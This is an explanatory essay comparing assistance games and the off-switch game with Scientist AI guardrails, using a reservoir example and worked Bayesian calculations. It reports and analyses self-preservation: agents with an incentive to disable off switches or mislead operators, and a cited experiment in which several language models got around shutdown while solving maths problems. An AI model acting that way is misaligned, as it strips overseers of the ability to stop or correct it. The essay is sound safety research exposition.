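# Deference to Humans or Conservative Refusal: Two Ways AI Uncertainty Is Meant to Produce Safety

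## What are the two designs, and what is each one uncertain about?

Assistance games and Scientist AI are two proposals for using uncertainty to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI agent both pursue the person's goal, which the agent does not fully know and must infer. Scientist AI is a design for a system that pursues no goal of its own. It estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, and a check called a guardrail uses those estimates to block actions that are too likely to cause harm. Designers hope that an agent in an assistance game will defer to people by announcing its plan and waiting for a person to approve it or switch the agent off. They hope Scientist AI will lead to refusal, in which the guardrail blocks an action or the system withholds an answer.

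Both proposals address the problem that nobody can write down everything an AI system should and should not do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a foolproof specification could require listing exponentially many unacceptable behaviours, so designers must accept less than a complete guarantee. They present their remedy, acting conservatively under uncertainty, as a continuation of work that Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others began in 2016. The two proposals differ in what the system should be uncertain about.

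### A reservoir before a storm

Suppose an AI system that controls a reservoir proposes opening the spill gates before a heavy storm to make room for the rain. The plan could be a mistake for two unrelated reasons. After a dry spring, residents might prefer to keep the water for crops and taps and accept a fuller reservoir during the storm. Or the release might flood a town downstream, if the river channel carries less water than the maps suggest. The system can be unsure about what the residents want, or about what the release would do, while being sure about the other.

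The residents of a real valley would disagree. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study an agent that serves many people with different preferences, and warn that these people may have reason to mislead it. For simplicity, suppose one operator at the dam knows what the residents want and speaks for them.

Decision theory has a standard way of choosing under doubt. The expected utility of an action a is

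EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and the utility U(o) is a number for how good that outcome is. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the largest total.

Being uncertain here means giving some probability to more than one hypothesis. The prior is the set of probabilities before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the set afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a gauge downstream read unusually high after modest rain. That reading is likely if silt has narrowed the channel and unlikely if the channel is clear, so it raises the probability of silt. A request from the operator last week to save water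 would likewise raise the probability that residents want to keep the water.

### Assistance games

The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring from a person's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot should not adopt the reward it infers as its own. If it did, a robot that watched people drink coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself.

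Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of a reward parameter θ, which determines how much everything is worth to the human. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior over it, observe the state of the world and each other's moves, and receive the same payoff, the human's actual reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), later also known as an "assistance game". *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Fern and colleagues' earlier work on "hidden-goal" problems, which modeled the person as part of the environment. In CIRL the person is a player, and so may have a reason to teach the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this structure. The person can compute what the robot will believe after each move and choose the move accordingly.

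The agent in such a game is uncertain about little besides the person's reward. The game's definition supplies the rules by which actions change the world, every reward the person might have, and a prior over those rewards. To learn from the person's behaviour, the agent also needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, for instance whether the person always picks the best option or sometimes slips. Earlier work mostly used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400, to try to better reflect the range of goals real people bring to an assistant.

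In this design, a person stops a bad action, provided the agent leaves them room to intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies that condition in the simplest assistance game about shutdown. The agent can carry out its plan at once, announce it and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. The paper proves that the agent does best to wait if it is unsure whether its plan is good and the person decides rationally. It adds that an off switch would be useful even if the agent knew the person's utility function exactly, since the person may know some fact that the agent lacks, as an operator who had seen the silt would.

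### Scientist AI

In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. A theory is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations, including how likely an action is to cause harm. The system is non-agentic, meaning it does not choose its outputs to bring something about. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe this as a bet on an architecture that directs growing capability into explanation and prediction rather than open-ended action. One intended use is as a guardrail on AI agents that others have built.

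*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design. Software first sorts the raw sources. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs enter the dataset as facts, and nearly everything else enters only as a record that someone said something. If a hydrologist wrote that the channel was clear, the dataset records that she wrote it, but whether the channel was clear remains uncertain and is assigned a probability. Training then pushes a model, the Predictor, towards the Bayesian posterior given this dataset. The training signal does not depend on what happens after people use the Predictor's answers.

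The Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, decides what to release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the log-odds of a harmful event compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is about as large as a rise from one in ten to slightly over one in two, so the check can react to small absolute risks.) LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives a toy example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent probability that they would, and a 30 per cent probability that releasing this figure would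 lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the Scaffold returns no prediction.

At the reservoir, the guardrail would check whether another system's action, opening the gates, risks flooding a town. Designers must first supply a prior that gives some weight to a correct theory, relevant data, a definition of the harmful event, a threshold, and a fallback policy for what happens after a refusal. The definition of harm is the hardest to supply. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They instead use an imperfect definition and spread the posterior over several readings of it, so the system is uncertain about what "harm" means as well as how rivers behave. Their formal guardrail also assumes that refusing is the conservative choice, though keeping the gates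 closed is risky too when a storm is coming.

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

One might expect an agent to become careful as soon as it is unsure. It need not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their analysis of the off switch from a well-known result: an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it knew the average reward. The proof only changes the order of two sums. Let the agent give probability P(θ) to each reward parameter, and suppose that θ has no influence on what follows an action. Then

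Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o; θ) = Σ_o P(o | a) · Ū(o), where Ū(o) = Σ_θ P(θ) · U(o; θ).

The left side is the expected utility of action a for the unsure agent, and the right side is the same action's expected utility for an agent certain that the utility function is the average, Ū. The two sides are equal for every action, so both agents make the same choice. For example, a reservoir system unsure what the residents want computes an average value for stored water. Its uncertainty affects that average but gives it no reason to ask the operator, so it uses the average to decide whether to open the gates.

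The CIRL paper gives an example in which a woman makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. She would make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, so if the robot sees her do that, its uniform prior narrows to a uniform belief between 0 and 1/3. Since it will learn nothing further, it chooses as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

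Her move did change what the robot makes, though. Without it, the robot would have relied on the prior, under which θ averages 1/2, and made fifty of each item (worth 50) rather than 90 of either one (worth 45). Because she and the robot share a payoff, she has a reason to consider how her move will affect what it makes. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more to her than one of each item, 1.02 against 1. But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, while making one of each would lead it to make fifty of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best joint strategy she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, giving up a little immediate value to inform the robot.

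An assistance game combines uncertainty about the reward with a person whose choices carry information about it. If those choices carried no information, the agent would gain nothing by waiting for the person's decision. Suppose the agent believes that the person will approve its plan with a fixed probability p, whatever the plan is worth. If the plan has expected utility U and shutdown has utility 0, waiting is worth pU. The agent can do at least as well by choosing the better of acting at once, which is worth U, and switching itself off, which is worth 0, so it never has a positive reason to wait.

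Averaging does the same to uncertainty about facts. A system with many theories of the river can weight each theory's probability of a flood by the theory's posterior probability and add the results into one number. A system certain of a single theory that gave the same number would judge the release identically. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes and that member is in the minority, it can approve a harmful action. If it uses its most alarmed member's estimate, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate, because the member who is right is also on the committee. When some theories are more plausible than others, the system can drop the implausible ones and use the most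 pessimistic of the rest. This gives a harm bound, an upper limit on the action's true probability of harm, which holds under conditions on the prior and the data.

The published guardrails differ in whether they weigh pessimistic theories more heavily than their probability warrants. The 2025 proposal would block an action if the probability of a violation exceeded a threshold under any plausible reading of the safety specification. The formal guardrail of 2026 uses the averaged posterior estimate, in which an alarming theory counts only for its posterior weight, so its caution has to come from where designers set the threshold. Even this version departs from expected utility, because it blocks any action that crosses the threshold, however useful, while an expected-utility calculation lets a large enough benefit outweigh a risk such as a possible flood.

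### An incentive and a rule

In the deference design, the system waits because it estimates that waiting will bring more of the person's reward than acting, not because it has been instructed to wait. At the dam, the system's only objective is to serve what residents want, and the operator's answer would reveal whether they want to keep the water. If the system's beliefs about the residents or about the operator's judgement change, the same calculation can favour opening the gates without asking.

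Refusal is a rule that designers impose on a system's output. The Predictor has no goal that depends on whether the gates open. Bengio and colleagues place the guardrail outside it, in the Scaffold, as an explicit safety criterion that people have chosen and can audit. Code compares the estimated risk of flooding with a threshold and keeps the gates closed if the risk is too high. If the Predictor underestimates the risk and the estimate falls below the threshold, the same code allows the release.

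## Why would an agent unsure of what people want let them stop it?

An AI agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A reservoir system told only to keep the water below a certain level, for example, would have a reason to disconnect any switch that might stop it from opening the gates. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to find out when an agent would do better to leave the switch working.

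### Three moves

The agent has a plan worth U to the person, where shutdown is worth 0. The person knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and can act at once (for instance by disabling the switch), wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

Because this is an assistance game, both players receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Person would switch it off | Person would allow the plan |
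|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The person's choice matters only in the first row. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U. The agent's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over the agent's belief. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. The agent does best to wait if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it does better to decide for itself.

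The plan at the reservoir is to open the spill gates before the storm. Suppose everyone agrees on what the release would do physically, and the only doubt is about what the residents want. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 that they want room for the storm water, which would make the release worth +10 to them, and 0.3 that they would rather keep the water, which would make it worth −20. The operator knows which is true and always decides accordingly.

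Opening the gates at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the system waits, the operator allows the release when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting is therefore better than opening the gates at once by Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. A system that could not wait would open the gates, since 1 is more than 0, and three times in ten it would drain water that the residents wanted to keep.

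### Why waiting is never worse

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this result. It assumes the person is rational, which here means that they allow the plan if U is at least 0 and stop it if U is negative. Under this assumption, the agent never loses by waiting for that person's decision, and it strictly gains if it gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The proof takes three steps.

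1. When the agent waits, the payoff is U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. In symbols, π(U)·U = max{U, 0}.
2. For every possible value of U, max{U, 0} is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so waiting is worth at least as much as acting at once and at least as much as switching off. Hence Δ ≥ 0.
3. Compared with acting at once, waiting gains the harm that the person prevents, which averages P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]. Compared with switching off, it gains the benefit that the person lets through, which averages P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0]. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. If the plan might be good and might be bad, both are positive, and so is Δ.

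In the reservoir example, the harm prevented averages 0.3 × 20 = 6 and the benefit let through averages 0.7 × 10 = 7. The smaller of the two is 6, as before.

The theorem holds at any level of confidence short of certainty. If the agent is certain that the plan is good, a rational person would only approve what it was going to do anyway, so Δ is 0. If the person might wrongly stop the plan, Δ becomes negative. An agent that is sure of its goal therefore has no reason to keep its off switch, and it has a reason to disable the switch if it expects the person to make mistakes.

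The reservoir example uses only two possible values, but the same reasoning applies with more. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the agent's belief about U to three numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good, and its average value if bad. A system that considered a thousand possible values for the release would have the same incentive to wait if those three numbers were still 0.7, 10 and −20.

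### The value of asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older result in decision theory. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. For someone who maximises expected utility and can learn at no cost, this value is never negative. If X is what the decision-maker will observe, and U(a) is the utility of choosing action a, then

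E[ max over a of E[U(a) | X] ] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)].

The left side is the value of observing X and then choosing the best action given what it reveals, and the right side is the value of choosing without observing X. The left side cannot be smaller, because someone who observes X can still choose whatever they would have chosen without it.

Suppose the operator merely told the reservoir system what residents want and left the decision to it. The system would open the gates if the release was worth 10 and keep them closed otherwise, for an expected value of 7. Without the information, its expected value would be 1, so the information is worth 6, the same as Δ.

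The two figures match because the operator makes the choice that the system would make if it had the operator's knowledge, so the system loses nothing by giving up control over the decision. If the operator had different goals from the system's, or misused what they knew, giving up control could leave the system worse off, even though information would still be valuable.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recast the interaction as a signalling game, in which a player with private knowledge sends a message to a player without it. The person tells the robot their preferences among possible actions, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate the person's utility from them. They prove again that the robot stays under the supervision of a rational person. In the variants they study, the person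 also has no incentive to lie, as one would expect when both players want the same outcome.

The original model is limited because it assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

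### A switch struck by lightning

The agent has an incentive to wait only if the person's choice is linked to the value of the plan. Suppose the operator would stop the release 30 per cent of the time, and a faulty circuit breaker then replaces the operator's switch. The breaker shuts the system down just as often, but regardless of what residents want. The two cases might look alike from the outside, but the agent has no incentive to wait for the breaker.

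But the breaker stops good releases as often as bad ones, so waiting to see whether it trips is worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, while opening the gates at once is worth 1. Δ is −0.3, so the system does better by bypassing the breaker.

The system would also learn different things from the two kinds of shutdown. If the operator presses the switch, the probability that residents want to keep the water rises from 0.3 to 1. If the breaker trips, it stays at 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use lightning as their example of a shutdown that carries no such information. If the person at the switch sometimes presses it by mistake, a press would raise the probability to somewhere between 0.3 and 1.

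### How strong is the incentive?

The size of Δ depends on how widely the agent's belief is spread and how far its average lies from zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this for a belief in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a rational person, the incentive works out as

Δ = σ·φ(μ/σ) − |μ|·Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Some values are:

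| Mean of belief | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.99 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.53 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Reading across a row, Δ grows as the agent becomes less sure. Reading down a column, it shrinks as the plan looks better on average, because the person is less likely to have a reason to stop it. The table would be the same for negative means. If a plan looks bad on average, the agent's best alternative is to switch itself off, and what it gains by waiting is the chance that the person will approve a plan it would otherwise have dropped. (The entry 0.00 is a rounded figure. The theorem guarantees that it is above zero.)

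An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still have very little reason to wait. If the reservoir system gave only a 1 per cent chance to residents wanting to keep the water, opening the gates at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting would be worth 9.9, so Δ would be 0.2. The game assumes that waiting does no harm, but with a storm approaching, an hour's delay could easily reduce the value of waiting by more than 0.2. The system would then do better to open the gates without asking. So learning more about the residents can weaken the system's reason to defer to them. Designers could strengthen that reason by making the system less sure than its evidence warrants, though this would also make it less useful.

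### Making the agent indifferent instead

Researchers had earlier tried to remove the agent's preference about shutdown without giving it a reason to want human control. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully knows, and a person ready to destroy it with explosives at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have nothing to gain by trying.

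In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this idea using a shutdown button. They call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They wanted a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses the button, while giving it no reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should build new agents only if they also obey the button, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. The simplest candidate uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and gives the agent a fixed utility c for shutting down if somebody does.

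They proved that c can be too low or too high. Suppose the reservoir system is certain that the release is worth 10, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator will press the button. The system could reduce that chance to zero by misleading the operator, but doing so would use up 1 unit of value. Misleading the operator is therefore worth 9, and leaving the operator alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × c. If c is below about 6.7, the system gains by misleading the operator. If c is well above 10, the system gains by getting someone to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to alarm people into pressing it. If c is exactly 10, the system does equally well whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to give up any value to influence the operator.

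Small incentives can easily upset that balance. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive form of indifference in which the agent, once it reaches the point of shutdown, receives whatever reward it would have earned by continuing. If avoiding that point would lose it a little reward, the agent lets people shut it down. But if it finds another use for the button's hardware, a slight benefit is enough to make it remove the button. In the reservoir example with c at 10, a gain of 0.1 from reusing the parts would be enough. The deferring system would gain the same 0.1 from the parts but lose 6 by giving up the operator's answer. It would even give up as much as 6 to repair a broken line to the operator, whereas an indifferent system would give up nothing.

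The deferring system has an advantage only if its goal really is to serve the person, a premise that indifference does not need. Before the off-switch game existed, Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about utility would make a system correctable. They imagined a system programmed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It is unsure what satisfies people, so it learns whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist if the programmers tried to shut it down to stop it from drugging people. It is unsure how to satisfy people but not whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it has no reason to treat the shutdown attempt as evidence that the goal is wrong.

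The off-switch game avoids this case by defining U as the plan's value to the person and treating a press of the switch as evidence about U. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result applies only to an agent that already tries to optimise a human's utility function, and that making such an agent is a hard open problem. The theorem explains why an agent with that goal would accept correction, but not how to give an agent that goal.

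### How far has anyone built this?

The largest test of an assistance game so far measured how well an agent helps. *AssistanceZero* by Laidlaw and colleagues puts a person and an AI assistant in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house they are building, so the assistant must work out the design from the person's actions. Both gain a point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and both lose a point for each mistake.

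Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even after they adjusted its rewards and training, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. Their own algorithm learns to predict the house and the person's next actions separately, then plans by searching through possible sequences of moves. With this algorithm, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house when working with a simulated person, and cut the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

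The simulated person had to resemble real builders, so the researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Models that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions predicted these people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with those models performed worst. A model that combined imitation of real players with some planning worked better. An assistant trained with it built 26 per cent of the house, compared with about 3 per cent for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

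Sixteen people then tried the system. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1, and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

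This study did not test deference, because the assistant could not announce a plan and wait for approval, and the person had no off switch. The assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It did respond to correction. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. But that correction came after the mistake, which was easy to undo and carried a penalty of only one point per wrong block. In the off-switch game, the person decides before the plan goes ahead, so they can stop a mistake that nobody could undo, such as draining a reservoir.

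To reduce noise in PPO training, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. Under the shared reward, stopping the person would lose the assistant whatever the person would have contributed. They also suggest applying assistance games to chatbots, with messages as moves and a second language model judging whether the hidden task was done, but leave this for future work.

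Work published in 2026 has been mostly theoretical. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* comes closest to the question of control, and finds that even a rational person may be unable to redirect an unsure robot. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2 and assumes the person acts as if building alone.

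If the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building A would always do this and someone building B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes sure of B and completes it with a block at the side, so a person who wants A cannot get it with either move.

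The paper's remedy is a robot that assumes the person chooses moves partly to inform it. This robot takes a side block as a signal for A, since someone who wanted B could have placed a block on top instead. It can then build whichever shape the person wants. In the off-switch game, the switch is already a clear signal, because a rational person presses it only when the plan is bad. The block-building results are calculations for idealised players and don't involve shutdown.

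*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how well an assistant can learn to help when it plays many rounds and sees the reward after each one, but never the preference that produced it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does address human control, but it leaves out uncertainty about preferences and studies when to use oversight if people can provide only a limited amount.

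Researchers have tested shutdown directly in language models, which companies train mainly by other methods. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept solving problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

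Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. They also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them.

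## Why would a system unsure how the world works refuse an action?

In the off-switch game, the reservoir system could predict what opening the gates would do but was unsure whether the residents wanted it. Suppose instead that everyone wants to keep the town downstream dry, but the system is unsure how the river will respond if it opens the gates. The operator has the same maps and gauge readings, so waiting for the operator's decision would add no information. The system needs another way to tell whether opening the gates is too dangerous.

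Nobody knows the true probability of a flood, so a guardrail can instead compare a bound on that probability with its threshold. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues found two main ways to calculate such a bound, one for independent data and one for data in which each observation can depend on earlier ones.

### Three theories of the river

Suppose the system has three theories about the channel below the dam, each with a prior probability of 1/3: it is clear, it has some silt, or it has heavy silt. Compared with heavy silt, a clear channel makes the gauge records 16 times as likely, and some silt makes them three times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the posteriors are 16/20, 3/20 and 1/20.

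Each theory also gives a probability that the release will flood the town. In the simplest version of the 2024 model, the system calculates it in two steps. The theory τ gives a probability for each state s that might follow an action a, and a separate specification gives the probability that this state counts as harm, H:

P(H | a, τ) = Σ_s P(s | a, τ) · P(H | s)

Under the heavy-silt theory, for example, the water might have a 0.5 chance of overflowing the banks, which always floods the town, and a 0.2 chance of just reaching the top, which floods it half the time. The probability of a flood is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. Under the other two theories it is much lower:

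| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a flood | Posterior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear channel | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Some silt | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Heavy silt | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The products in the last column add up to an average risk of about 0.034. If the guardrail refuses only actions with an average risk above 0.05, it lets the gates open. But the system also estimates a one in twenty chance that the true risk is 0.60, twelve times the threshold.

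### A weighted search for a cautious theory

For independent data, the system in the 2024 paper finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, then uses that theory's probability of harm alone as its bound. At the reservoir, the heavy silt theory has the largest product, 0.03. Its probability of harm is 0.60, so the bound is 0.60 and the guardrail refuses the release.

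The search accounts for plausibility as well as danger. If new readings lowered the posterior of the "heavy silt" hypothesis to 0.004, its product would be 0.0024. The "some silt" hypothesis would then have the largest product, about 0.003, and the bound would fall to 0.02.

Bengio and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.3 that, after enough observations, this bound never falls below the true risk. They assume that observations are drawn independently from the same distribution, that the true theory is on the system's list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories on the list predict the same distribution. The list may be infinite, as long as its theories can be numbered one after another.

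The proof relies on an established result about Bayesian learning: under these conditions, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1. From some point on, it must be higher than the posterior of any other theory. Write τ* for the true theory, τ̃ for the theory that the search picks, h(τ) for the probability of harm under a theory, and D for the data. Then

P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

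The first inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the second because the search picked the theory with the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

Before that point, the bound can fail. If the heavy silt theory is true but an unlucky run of readings has pushed its posterior down to 0.004, the search gives a bound of 0.02 while the true risk is 0.60. The proposition does not specify how many observations are needed, and the system cannot check whether it has made enough, because it does not know which theory is true.

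The number depends on how differently the theories predict the data. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows on average by a fixed amount, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the gauge actually reads high on half of all wet days. If a rival theory predicts 90 per cent, its posterior falls by a factor of 100 relative to the true theory's after about nine wet days. If it predicts 60 per cent, the same fall takes about 226 wet days.

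### When the data are not independent

Observations of a reservoir's water level are not independent, because today's level depends on yesterday's and both depend on when the system opened the gates. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independence unrealistic and drop it in the second half of their analysis.

Without it, the true theory may never overtake its rivals. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and its only rival has the other 0.99. The true theory gives a dry first week a probability of 0.1, the rival gives it a probability of 1, and their predictions are identical from then on. If the first week is dry, which happens one time in ten, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.001 and stays there, however much data the system collects.

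The posterior of the true theory is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The paper shows that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that it never falls below δ times its prior is at least 1 − δ. With a prior of 1/3 and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the posterior never falls below 1/30.

The reason is that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which rises as the theory becomes less plausible, does not increase on average. Suppose the true theory and one rival each start at 1/2, so the reciprocal is 2. Under the true theory the gauge reads high 50 per cent of the time, and under the rival it reads high 90 per cent of the time. After a high reading, the true theory's posterior is 0.25/0.70 and the reciprocal is 2.8. After a low reading, the posterior is 0.25/0.30 and the reciprocal is 1.2. Since the true theory holds, the two readings are equally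 likely, and the reciprocal still averages 2.

Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, someone could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that point. The price reaches that point exactly when the posterior falls to a tenth of the prior, so the chance of the posterior ever falling that far is at most 10 per cent.

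This result already bounds the probability of harm by the largest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. But the bound is often too loose to be useful. In the reservoir example with δ = 0.1, it is 0.03 ÷ (0.1 × 1/3) = 0.9. With δ = 0.01 it is 9, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The plausible set

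Proposition 4.5 gives a tighter bound by leaving out implausible theories and taking the highest risk among the rest. To decide which theories to keep, rank them from the highest posterior to the lowest and choose a cut-off α between 0 and 1. The theory in place n belongs to the plausible set if

P(n | D) ≥ α · [P(1 | D) + P(2 | D) + … + P(n | D)]

A theory is in the set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The set always includes the most probable theory and is always finite, even if the full list of theories is not. For example, if the top theory has a posterior of 0.80 and α = 0.04, at most six theories can qualify.

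The harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. It comes with a guarantee if

α < δ · P(i*)

where P(i*) is the prior of the true theory and δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept. If the condition holds, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the bound is at least as high as the true risk, at every moment and for every action the system might consider.

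With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ · P(i*), so it stays above α. The sum in square brackets is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. The set therefore includes the true theory, and the highest risk given by any theory in the set is at least the true risk.

### How the cut-off changes the answer

Only α changes between rows of the next table. The posteriors and flood probabilities at the reservoir stay the same, as does the refusal threshold of 0.05.

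| α | Theories in the set | Harm bound | Decision | Guaranteed chance that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Clear channel | 0.001 | Open the gates | 40% |
| 0.1 | Clear channel, some silt | 0.02 | Open the gates | 70% |
| 0.04 | All three | 0.60 | Refuse | 88% |

With α = 0.1, some silt qualifies because 0.15 is more than 0.1 × 0.95. Heavy silt does not, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. With α = 0.04, heavy silt qualifies too, and its estimate becomes the bound. (The last column is 1 − α/P(i*), with a prior of 1/3 for each theory. It is a minimum, calculated before any data come in.)

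With α = 0.1, the bound of 0.02 is lower than the average risk of 0.034. Heavy silt has only a twentieth of the weight in the average but still adds 0.03 to it. Once heavy silt has dropped out of the set, it has no effect on the maximum. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory can therefore be less cautious than one that uses the average.

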